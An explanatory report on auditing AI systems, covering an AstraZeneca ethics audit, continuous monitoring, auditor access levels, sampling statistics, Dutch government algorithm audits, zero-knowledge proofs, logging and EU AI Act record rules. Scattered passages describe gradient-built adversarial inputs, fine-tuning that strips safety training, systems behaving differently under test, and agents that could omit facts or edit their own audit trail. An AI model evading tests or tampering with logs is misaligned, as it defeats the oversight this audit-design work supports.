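Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, studied an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca. For 12 months they sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The company's internal audit department coordinated the work of an outside firm, so the audit falls somewhere between internal and external.

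The audit criteria came from five principles that AstraZeneca had published in November 2020. One was fairness, which included a commitment to use "robust, inclusive datasets". In late 2021 the auditors examined how the company governed AI as a whole and then looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and read samples of documentation. They did not inspect code or test any model, which surprised some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

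AstraZeneca found it difficult from the start to decide what counted as AI. The internal audit staff feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared needless paperwork for methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistics. The company gave up on a precise definition and listed examples instead. A statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis was out of scope, while an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial was in scope. This was workable, but it did not give the company an inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to choose the projects for close review, and the business could leave out the worst cases, even unintentionally.

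The company's business areas operated independently and had different ideas of risk. Researchers who worked with patient data thought of harm to patients, while the sales side tended to think of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same procedure everywhere to check compliance with rules, and adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each area. Systems from outside suppliers were a harder problem. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, an employee said the company had tried and failed to get access to it. If audits don't cover such systems, managers have a reason to outsource their riskiest projects.

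Measuring results was the least settled part of the audit. The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi found these conversations the most fruitful part, and conclude that metrics are more useful for provoking discussion than for declaring a system ethical. That may be true for a company trying to learn, but discussion does not produce a finding, so it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether the company met its criteria.

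The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, but staff in some parts of the company still had not heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. Several interviewees worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention, much as Power would have predicted.

Mökander and Floridi did not measure the audit's effects on the AI systems, so their study cannot show that it made any of them safer or fairer. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctorate, through a studentship that Oxford University administered, and both authors acknowledge that this risked putting pressure on them to produce welcome results. Other big companies with independent divisions will probably have similar trouble with scope and standards. A start-up with one product might have neither problem, but it could hardly spare 2,000 hours for an audit.

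### Checks that run while the system is in use

Even a thorough audit goes out of date. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms changed so much that the model's alerts rose by 43 per cent, and it had to be taken out of use for a time. An audit from the previous year would not have revealed this problem.

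In continuous auditing, software repeats the checks automatically while the system is in use and reports any breach to an auditor. Accountants have discussed the idea since the 1980s. For the hiring tool, a program could recalculate the women's impact ratio every Monday and alert the audit team if it fell below 0.80. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that continuous auditing also spares staff from repeated requests for records. However, engineers have to build and maintain the software, someone has to audit it, and the process transfers a lot of sensitive data. Gomez, Buick and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature of the options they compare.

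Few existing methods are suited to automated auditing, because most assume that a person starts the audit, collects the documents and writes the report. SMACTR depends on interviews and ethical review, which people have to carry out. Software toolkits can calculate a fairness measure in seconds, but someone still has to supply the criterion, connect the toolkit to live data and decide who receives the result. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), which proposes its own framework, rated earlier ones on governance, operations and audit, and found none that was advanced in all three. It credited SMACTR with a repeatable workflow and clear roles. Some of the more technical proposals had little connection to governance.

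The people who would have to run such checks report similar gaps. In 2025 NIST held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants said they lacked standards to monitor against, did not know which commercial tools anyone had vetted, and were unsure what should happen once a monitor found an anomaly.

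Hospitals offer some of the clearest working examples. Vanderbilt's medical centre developed a dashboard called VAMOS that tracks the accuracy, fairness and drift of its AI tools in real time, and Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that other health systems are forming a network around it. These hospitals are exceptions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026) found that most radiology AI in use still lacked robust monitoring.

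A monitoring dashboard becomes part of an audit only when someone has decided in advance which reading counts as a failure and who must respond. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives the example of sending an alert if accuracy differs between patient groups by more than 10 per cent, then having data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts decide whether to retrain the model. *AEGIS*, a system for controlling updates to medical AI, has stricter rules. In a trial on public sepsis data, a new version had to catch at least 65 per cent of true cases, and one that met this minimum but caught under 66 per cent needed a clinical review. The trial tested whether the rules worked as intended, not whether the sepsis model was fit for patients, and no hospital was using the system.

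Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose the hiring tool is fair and the program tests each week's applicants for a difference between women and men, raising an alarm when *p* is below 0.05. Each week has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. Staff who get several false alarms a year soon stop reading them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.001 reduces the yearly chance to about 5 per cent, but the program then takes longer to detect a real problem. Dolin and colleagues therefore want monitoring methods with explicit guarantees about their error rates. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, similarly propose that auditors keep estimating the risk that a system is breaching a requirement, instead of treating each test as conclusive.

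### Early access and unpublished results

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an outside audit of the social network by auditors who had only part of its code. They listed the points where they could get no further, and where a SMACTR team could have asked an engineer or looked up a setting. Starting an audit early also saves money. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that fixing a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much in the testing phase as in the design phase. Because internal auditors stay with the company, they can also check six months later whether a repair has lasted.

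Internal audits don't reassure outsiders, who seldom see the results and may regard the process as "marking one's own homework", a complaint that Gomez and colleagues report. Raji and colleagues concede that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company has an internal audit at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found internal audit "almost entirely absent", with seven companies scoring zero.

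Defenders reply that the proper audience for an internal audit is the board, which can question managers, delay a launch or dismiss someone, and so can act as a forum in Bovens's sense. Gomez and colleagues propose that the head of audit report directly to the board, and that staff who move into auditing wait before they audit controls they helped design. Outside specialists could join the most sensitive reviews. Raji and colleagues add that internal audits produce documents that an external auditor can use later. Engineers may also speak more freely if they do not expect their words to be published.

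This is a good answer for a board that wants to know about problems, but it doesn't help an applicant rejected by the hiring tool, who cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The vendor could partly address this objection by publishing the audit's scope and criteria, and the number of serious findings it has yet to fix, none of which would reveal how the tool scores applicants.

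## What can an outside auditor find out, and with what access?

An applicant who distrusts the vendor's internal audit might trust an outside auditor more, but outside auditors can report only on what they see. One may get only a login to the hiring tool, while another may get a copy of the model, the training data and a week with the engineers. Both could report that they "found no evidence of bias", and a reader who didn't know what access each had would give the two reports equal weight.

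### Grades of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal parameters and computations, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results, as well as interviews with staff.

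| Access | What the auditor of the hiring tool gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A login | On these 2,000 matched applications, the tool passed fewer women than men | No application would make the tool treat a woman worse than a man |
| Grey-box (partial internal) | The exact score behind each pass or rejection | Most of the rejected women missed the cut-off by less than a point | The tool makes no use of an applicant's sex |
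| White-box | The model itself | The tool infers applicants' sex from their hobbies, and its scores change when the auditor blocks that signal | The vendor tested for this problem before release |
| Documents, data and staff | Training data, test reports, interviews | The vendor knew about the gap in March and released the tool in April | The version now in use treats women and men alike |

White-box access gives an auditor all of a model's parameters but not the vendor's documents, so the auditor may not know what data the vendor trained the model on or which warnings the vendor ignored.

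Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss the odd inputs that cause unusual failures. They also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the tester cannot tell how the model would behave without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decision helps little, because the explanation often does not match how the model reached the decision.

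An auditor with white-box access can search for failures directly, usually by using gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A program can follow the gradients to build an input that makes the model fail. For language models, this input is often a string of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think to type. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. Several research teams have undone almost all of a language model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it.

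More ambitiously, auditors can use white-box access to look for evidence that a failure will not happen. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Transcripts show only how it behaved in the tested conversations. With white-box access, an auditor can try to train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander, because a model that does not represent the difference cannot act on it. But the classifier may also have failed because the auditor chose the wrong kind, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

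Documents and data can reveal problems that testers have missed. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If the hiring tool's auditor learns that the vendor tested for sex bias but never looked at career breaks, the auditor can start there.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than audits with deeper access. They also suit AI systems well, because an auditor can query the hiring tool thousands of times, while a human recruiter would soon notice thousands of fictitious résumés.

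The two positions are compatible, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Even that minimum is of little use to an auditor unless the login leads to the same version and settings that real applicants face.

Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It may hold for the hiring tool's performance on typical applications, but an auditor could not learn whether the vendor ignored a warning by submitting test applications, however many they sent.

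A system may also behave differently when it is being tested than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. An auditor therefore needs several kinds of evidence, so that a single deception is unlikely to distort all of them in the same way.

### How many tests does it take to find a rare failure?

Suppose the hiring tool has a fault that makes it discard one application in 1,000 unread. An auditor who submits 1,000 test applications has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the fault. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests.

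The same arithmetic gives the value of a clean result. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

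*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, an auditor who runs *n* tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the tool's failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 per cent, which still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million applications. Lowering it to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure. If a person has to judge whether each decision was reasonable and spends a minute on each, that takes 5,000 hours, two and a half times as long as AstraZeneca's entire audit.

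The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and auditors can easily break both assumptions. If an auditor writes 100 applications and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound would then be about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 applications came from people with foreign qualifications, the bound for that group after a clean result is about 5 per cent.

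A low average failure rate also offers little protection against someone searching for an input that makes the system fail, because they need only one. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system behaves. A white-box search might find a one-in-a-billion input in an afternoon. But if it finds nothing, the auditor cannot estimate a failure rate from that result, because the search did not sample inputs at random.

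### Nine Dutch government algorithms

Some outside auditors, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), have a legal right to inspect the records of government bodies. The Court published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* in 2022.

The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court developed its own audit framework for an earlier investigation, *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT general controls, which determine who can access or change a system and whether it has backups. The fifth heading, ethics, applies to all the others. Each heading has a list of risks, with questions for the auditors to answer and score. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

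*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that three of the nine algorithms audited met the basic requirements. The Court warns against drawing general conclusions about the Dutch government from these results, because it chose algorithms that were in use, had large effects on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems.

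| What the algorithms do | Met the requirements? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match traffic fines to vehicle owners; judge medical fitness to drive; check welfare payments | Yes | The organisations had taken measures against the important risks |
| Assess claims for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid to businesses | No | The organisations could not show that only the right staff could see or change the algorithm |
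| Check the quality of passport photographs | No | A supplier ran the software, and the agency could not verify that it worked properly |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | No | The ministry had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | No | The police did not check for bias and had not assessed the effects on privacy |

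The three that passed were all technically simple. But so were four of the six that failed, so complexity does not explain the results.

The auditors could usually see the models and found that their workings could be explained in outline. The exception was the passport software. The agency had signed a contract without clear terms about the algorithm and did not know which features of a photograph the software used, and the Court could not find out either. The software might therefore have been rejecting photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others. A black-box test could have helped, in which auditors submitted photographs of people from different groups and compared the rejection rates, much as Gender Shades tested commercial face classifiers.

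Most findings concerned missing controls. Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and the Court concluded that it could not rule bias out. This is a much weaker claim than finding that an algorithm discriminates.

The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own technology and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them, and accepted the officers' assurance that this was possible. Some of the organisations disputed the Court's conclusions. The police, for example, concluded that the separate law on police data did not require a data-protection assessment for their crime-forecasting system, but the Court's framework referred to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in its announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms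 finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

The Court has kept auditing algorithms, but slowly. In February 2025 the state secretary for the interior told parliament, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that the Court would examine three that year, as in previous years. In October 2024 the Court had published a first overview of the government's use of AI, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. It counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tried, and about half had not had a proper risk assessment, as DutchNews reported in *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). At three a year, the Court would need 40 years to audit the 120 systems then in regular use.

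In 2026 the Court applied the same framework to another police system, iTrechter, and reported the results in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its annual audit of the justice ministry. iTrechter searches data from motorway number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime, and officers decide which hits to follow up. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them wholly or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

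However, the police had not carried out a data-protection assessment, which the Court said the law required in this case. They also did not systematically record what the hits led to, so even an auditor with a legal right to every record could not find out how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result.

### Access and secrecy

Most outside auditors have no such right and depend on the developer's consent, although researchers can test a public system without it, at some legal risk. Developers have reasons to hesitate. One is that they cannot take back a copy of a model the way they can cancel a login. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes an example. In February 2023, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside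 researchers, and the complete model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers. The auditor would send in programs that analyse the model's internals and get back the results but never the parameters. The auditor could first practise on a mock version of the model. Alternatively, the auditor could work on site in a secure room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts can also penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

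These safeguards are imperfect, because a clever recipient could reconstruct the parameters from some results that look harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request. They also observe that developers regularly hire researchers from competitors, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would.

Hurel and colleagues set out which kinds of access create which dangers. They drew on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts, and put the results into a matrix with kinds of access down the side and security risks across the top. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix, in simplified wording, looks like this:

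| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

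Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who can only send queries can still look for ways around the safeguards or collect enough answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Access to evaluation results also carries risk, because they can contain a list of the model's known weaknesses.

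The full matrix also has columns for stolen passwords and for access that nobody switched off after the audit. Both make most other attacks easier, so some simple precautions, such as logins that expire automatically, are worthwhile in any audit.

The researchers also group access into three levels, roughly black-, grey- and white-box. These access levels are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which describe how much confidence an audit gives.

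Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their work, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed frontier models, but not regulators. A matrix for the hiring vendor would look quite different, because the vendor's worst leak might be a million CVs.

A bigger limitation for anyone negotiating an audit is that the matrix has no column for what the auditor would learn, so a developer could cite any "high" rating as a reason to refuse access. The auditor's best reply is to name the claim that the access would support and ask whether a safer arrangement could support it as well.

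### Proving a result without showing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, an auditee can prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the model or the private data that went into it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built software for running audits this way. In their main example, a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model, whose parameters it wants to keep secret.

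The institution first gives the auditor a commitment to the model, a short string of characters calculated from all its parameters. The string does not reveal the parameters, but changing any of them would change the string. The institution makes a similar commitment to the set of approved inputs. Its software then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. The institution has to prove that it knows a secret *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the calculation, *x* is the public input and *y* is the public result.

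The software runs the calculation and encodes all the steps in a polynomial. A false step would make the polynomial fail the required equations at nearly every point, so the auditor's software can check a few points without repeating the calculation. If those points satisfy the equations, the auditor can be practically certain that the committed model produced the score from an approved input.

The method is slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues ran a simple model with 110 parameters in about five millionths of a second, but proving the result took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. For an image-recognition model with 3.5 million parameters, the proof took about eight seconds. The most capable language models are far larger, and proving time is the main obstacle to using the method on large models. For now, the method suits an occasional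 audit of a disputed decision better than a check on every decision. A company that makes decisions constantly could prove a random sample of them, but this would give weaker assurance about the rest.

Suppose the hiring vendor used such a proof to show that, in last year's log, women passed at 85 per cent of the men's rate. The auditor could confirm the figure without seeing any applications. But the proof would apply only to the log that the vendor committed to, and the vendor might have removed some rejected women before committing to it. The auditor also could not learn from the proof whether the impact ratio was the right measure or 0.80 the right threshold.

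If the vendor also proved that the approved model had produced a particular applicant's score, the proof would cover a rounded version of the model. The rounding can introduce an error of up to one part in a thousand, which could matter to an applicant right at the cut-off.

The proof also does not show whether the committed model is the one in use, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. A dishonest vendor could keep proving things about the approved model while scoring applicants with a different one. To close the gap, an auditor needs separate evidence from the live service, such as hardware that certifies which program is running or a tamper-evident log that ties every score to the commitment.

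Finally, a proof can cover only a property that someone chose in advance, while an auditor reading the applications might notice a problem nobody had thought to check for.

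## What must be built and recorded before a system can be audited?

An auditor can read old applications only if somebody kept them. A legal right to see every record doesn't help if nobody made the records, as the Netherlands Court of Audit found with the police system iTrechter.

A law or contract that only requires a system to be "auditable" leaves the vendor to decide what to save. A usable requirement states which records the vendor must make and when, how long they must be kept, who may see them, and which results an auditor should be able to reproduce from them. For the hiring tool it might read: "At the moment the tool scores an application, it records the application, the tool's version, the score and the cut-off. The employer keeps these records for two years and gives them to the equality regulator, or to an auditor the regulator has appointed, within ten working days of a request.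 The auditor must be able to rerun the tool on any application and get the same score to within 0.1 points, and to recalculate the year's pass rates for women and men."

Each part of the requirement keeps the vendor from complying in a way that is useless to an auditor. If the requirement did not specify when the log must be recorded, the vendor could reconstruct it the week before the audit. Without the requirement's last sentence, the vendor could hand over 40,000 pages from which nobody could recalculate anything.

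The choice of result matters because different results need different records:

| Result to reproduce | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's score | The application as the tool received it, the exact model file and the settings | The vendor has to keep old versions in working order |
| The year's impact ratio | Every outcome, and applicants' sex | A missing batch of records can change the answer |
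| The model itself | The training data, the code and the random choices made in training | A large model may not come out identical even with all of these |

Most audits of the hiring tool would need only the first two.

### The measures researchers propose

*Making It Possible for the Auditing of AI* (Li and Goel, 2024) reviews the research on AI audits and on what makes a system auditable. As Verma and colleagues quote it, the measures that help are traceability, accessibility, reproducibility, transparency, understandability and explainability.

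Traceability lets an auditor follow a rejection back to the version of the system that produced it, the data behind that version and the person who approved its release. Accessibility means that the auditor can get at those records and at the system. A vendor could have perfect traceability but keep the records in a format that only its own engineers can open. Reproducibility means that the auditor can repeat a calculation and get the same result. The other three measures mostly affect whether the auditor can understand the records.

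All of this depends on documentation and logs. An auditor could use the tool's datasheet to check whether the training data included applicants with foreign qualifications, and its model card to check whether the vendor intended the tool for senior posts. Both documents describe the system in general, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to one applicant needs a log.

Verma and colleagues blame much of the difficulty of auditing AI on incomplete documentation and poor logging. Developers often work on several projects at once and see documentation as slow and optional, and the rules on what they must document are less clear than in healthcare.

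There has been little evidence about which auditability measures are worth the effort. Li and Goel (2024), in *Operationalizing AI Auditability Measures*, described earlier proposals as "conjectures without concrete evidence of their efficacy". They set out to survey audit practitioners about which measures matter most, and to test experimentally how they affect whether an audit is feasible, effective and efficient. It makes sense to separate these outcomes, because a complete log might make an audit feasible but still take an auditor three months to read.

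### One rejected application

An entry in the hiring tool's log might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 |
| Time of scoring | 14 May 2026, 09:32:07 |
| Application | Stored copy, with its fingerprint |
| Tool | Version 4.2, with the fingerprint of the model file |
| Score and cut-off | 61.4; cut-off 62.0 |
| Outcome | Reject |
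| Human review | Recruiter 17 opened the file at 09:40:10 and confirmed the rejection at 09:40:14 |
| Notice to applicant | Sent 15 May 2026 |

The fingerprints work like the commitments in a zero-knowledge proof, so an auditor can tell if anyone has changed a file since.

| Audit question | What the auditor can learn from the entry |
|---|---|
| Which version rejected the applicant? | Version 4.2 |
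| Would the tool give the same score again? | The auditor can check, if the vendor kept version 4.2 |
| Did a person review the rejection before the applicant heard of it? | A recruiter had the file open for four seconds |
| Why was the score 61.4? | Nothing; this takes access to the model |
| Did the tool disadvantage women? | Nothing; the entry omits the applicant's sex, and one decision could not settle it anyway |
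| Was 62.0 a reasonable cut-off? | Nothing; the auditor needs to know who chose it and on what evidence |
| Does the log contain every application? | Very little; a gap in the numbering would reveal a deleted entry, but an application that never entered the log leaves no gap |

The answer to the last question can change the result of an audit. In the earlier example, 600 of 2,000 men and 315 of 1,500 women passed, which gave an impact ratio of 0.70. If the vendor left 188 rejected women out of the log, the women's pass rate would appear as 24 per cent and the ratio would just reach 0.80. Every remaining entry would be accurate, so the auditor would need a count from a separate system, such as the website through which people apply, to catch the omission. If the website received 3,500 applications and the log has 3,312, the auditor can ask for the other 188.

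### What developers log in practice

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They chose projects with some sign of attention to responsible AI, such as the use of a software library for measuring fairness or protecting privacy. The projects contained 2,937 relevant log statements, which are lines of code that tell a program to record something. The researchers classified a random sample of 340:

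| What the statement recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned parameters | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the categories was a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability. If none of the unclear statements recorded such a measure either, finding none in 340 statements means, by the rule of three, that the true share could be up to about 0.9 per cent, or some 26 statements across all 85 projects. Yet 14 of the projects called a fairness library, so some developers were apparently calculating fairness measures without logging them.

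The researchers also surveyed practitioners, but only 22 replied, a response rate of 0.8 per cent. Twelve answered a question about whether their logging supported responsible AI. One, who logged during training and compared models for imbalances between classes, said, "It doesn't really".

These results concern code that developers had published, and much of their logging was about training. A bank or a hospital may log far more once a system is in use, and a developer may put fairness results in a report instead of a log. But the sample should have been favourable, since Foalem and colleagues looked only at projects that had shown some interest in the subject. They recommend logging group and individual fairness, the parameters that set how strongly a model protects privacy, and estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction, among other things.

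### When an agent makes the decision

A single log is not enough to audit an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by using other software. Suppose the employer asks an agent to draw up a shortlist, and the agent reads the applications in a mailbox, looks up candidates online, summarises each CV, sends the summary to the scoring tool and emails the rejected candidates. The agent might leave a candidate's best qualification out of the summary, and an auditor who saw only the scoring tool's log would miss the omission, even if the log were flawless.

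To find that mistake, the auditor has to follow one application through all the programs. This is much easier if every program includes the same case number in its log entries. For each step, the combined logs should include the instruction the agent was following, the tool it called, what it sent, what came back and whether a person approved the action. They should also include a copy of any web page the agent relied on, since the page may change before the audit.

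The agent may take different steps the second time, so rerunning it may not reproduce the decision. The auditor has to replay the recorded steps instead. The agent's own account of its reasons is unreliable for the same reason as a language model's explanation of an answer, so it is a poor substitute for the record.

The trail also needs protection from the agent, which may have permission to edit files. The programs that the agent uses can write the entries themselves, and the employer can link the entries in a chain. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, each new fingerprint also covers the previous one:

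*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate the chain from the altered entry onwards, so the employer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps every night. An auditor can then detect any later change to entries made before the fingerprint was sent. But the chain cannot reveal an action that no program recorded.

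### The records required by the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act specifies these records more fully than any other law. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The hiring vendor would be the "provider" and the employer the "deployer". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026.

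The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Before release, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the Act sets no values, so the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds itself. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable.

The rules on data governance cover where the data came from, how they were prepared, and possible biases and gaps. The provider must also consider what the data are supposed to measure. If the makers of the American health algorithm had recorded that they were using the cost of past care to represent illness, an auditor could have challenged that assumption without running any tests.

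The technical documentation describes the system's design, its known risks, its accuracy for particular groups, and the changes made over its lifetime. It also includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

| Record | When the provider makes it | How long it must be kept | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Before release, with updates afterwards | 10 years after release | National authorities, and the outside assessor if there is one |
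| Logs of the system's operation | Automatically, throughout its life | At least six months | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Training, validation and testing data | During development | Not on the Act's 10-year list | National authorities and any outside assessor, where their work requires it |

The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years, but logs for at least six months. In the second year after a rejection, an auditor could still read how the tool was meant to work but might find no record of what it did to the applicant. An auditor who arrived in January to check the previous year's impact ratio might find records for only the second half of the year. Because the Act also requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", an authority could argue that a year is appropriate for hiring, but it would be simpler for the rules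 to specify a year.

The Act also does not specify which results an auditor should be able to reproduce. For most systems, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and the provider works out which events to record. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could study false matches from these records, but the minimum log would not contain the image of someone the system failed to recognise.

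Logs can also be scattered, because an agent may use tools from five companies. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, which the provider could use to obtain their logs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

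National authorities get full access to the documentation and datasets when they need it for their work. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. These provisions give no access to journalists, researchers or rejected applicants. (The largest online platforms also face compulsory audits under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.)

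The 2026 amendment gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that deals with AI. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. It can order companies to keep data and documents and can appoint independent auditors.

### When the provider can assess itself

The hiring tool is high-risk, but no outside body has to examine it before release. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers themselves evaluate nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems. This contradicts Verma and colleagues, who write that approved outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, evaluate systems used in hiring and education.

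The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that the technical documentation shows the tool complies. It also checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool after release match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, for which it alone is responsible.

Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has accepted for the purpose) or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. It examines the documentation, can see the datasets and runs its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can inspect the model's parameters. After approval, it carries out periodic audits, and its certificates for stand-alone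 systems last at most four years. For AI built into a product with its own safety law, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in that law.

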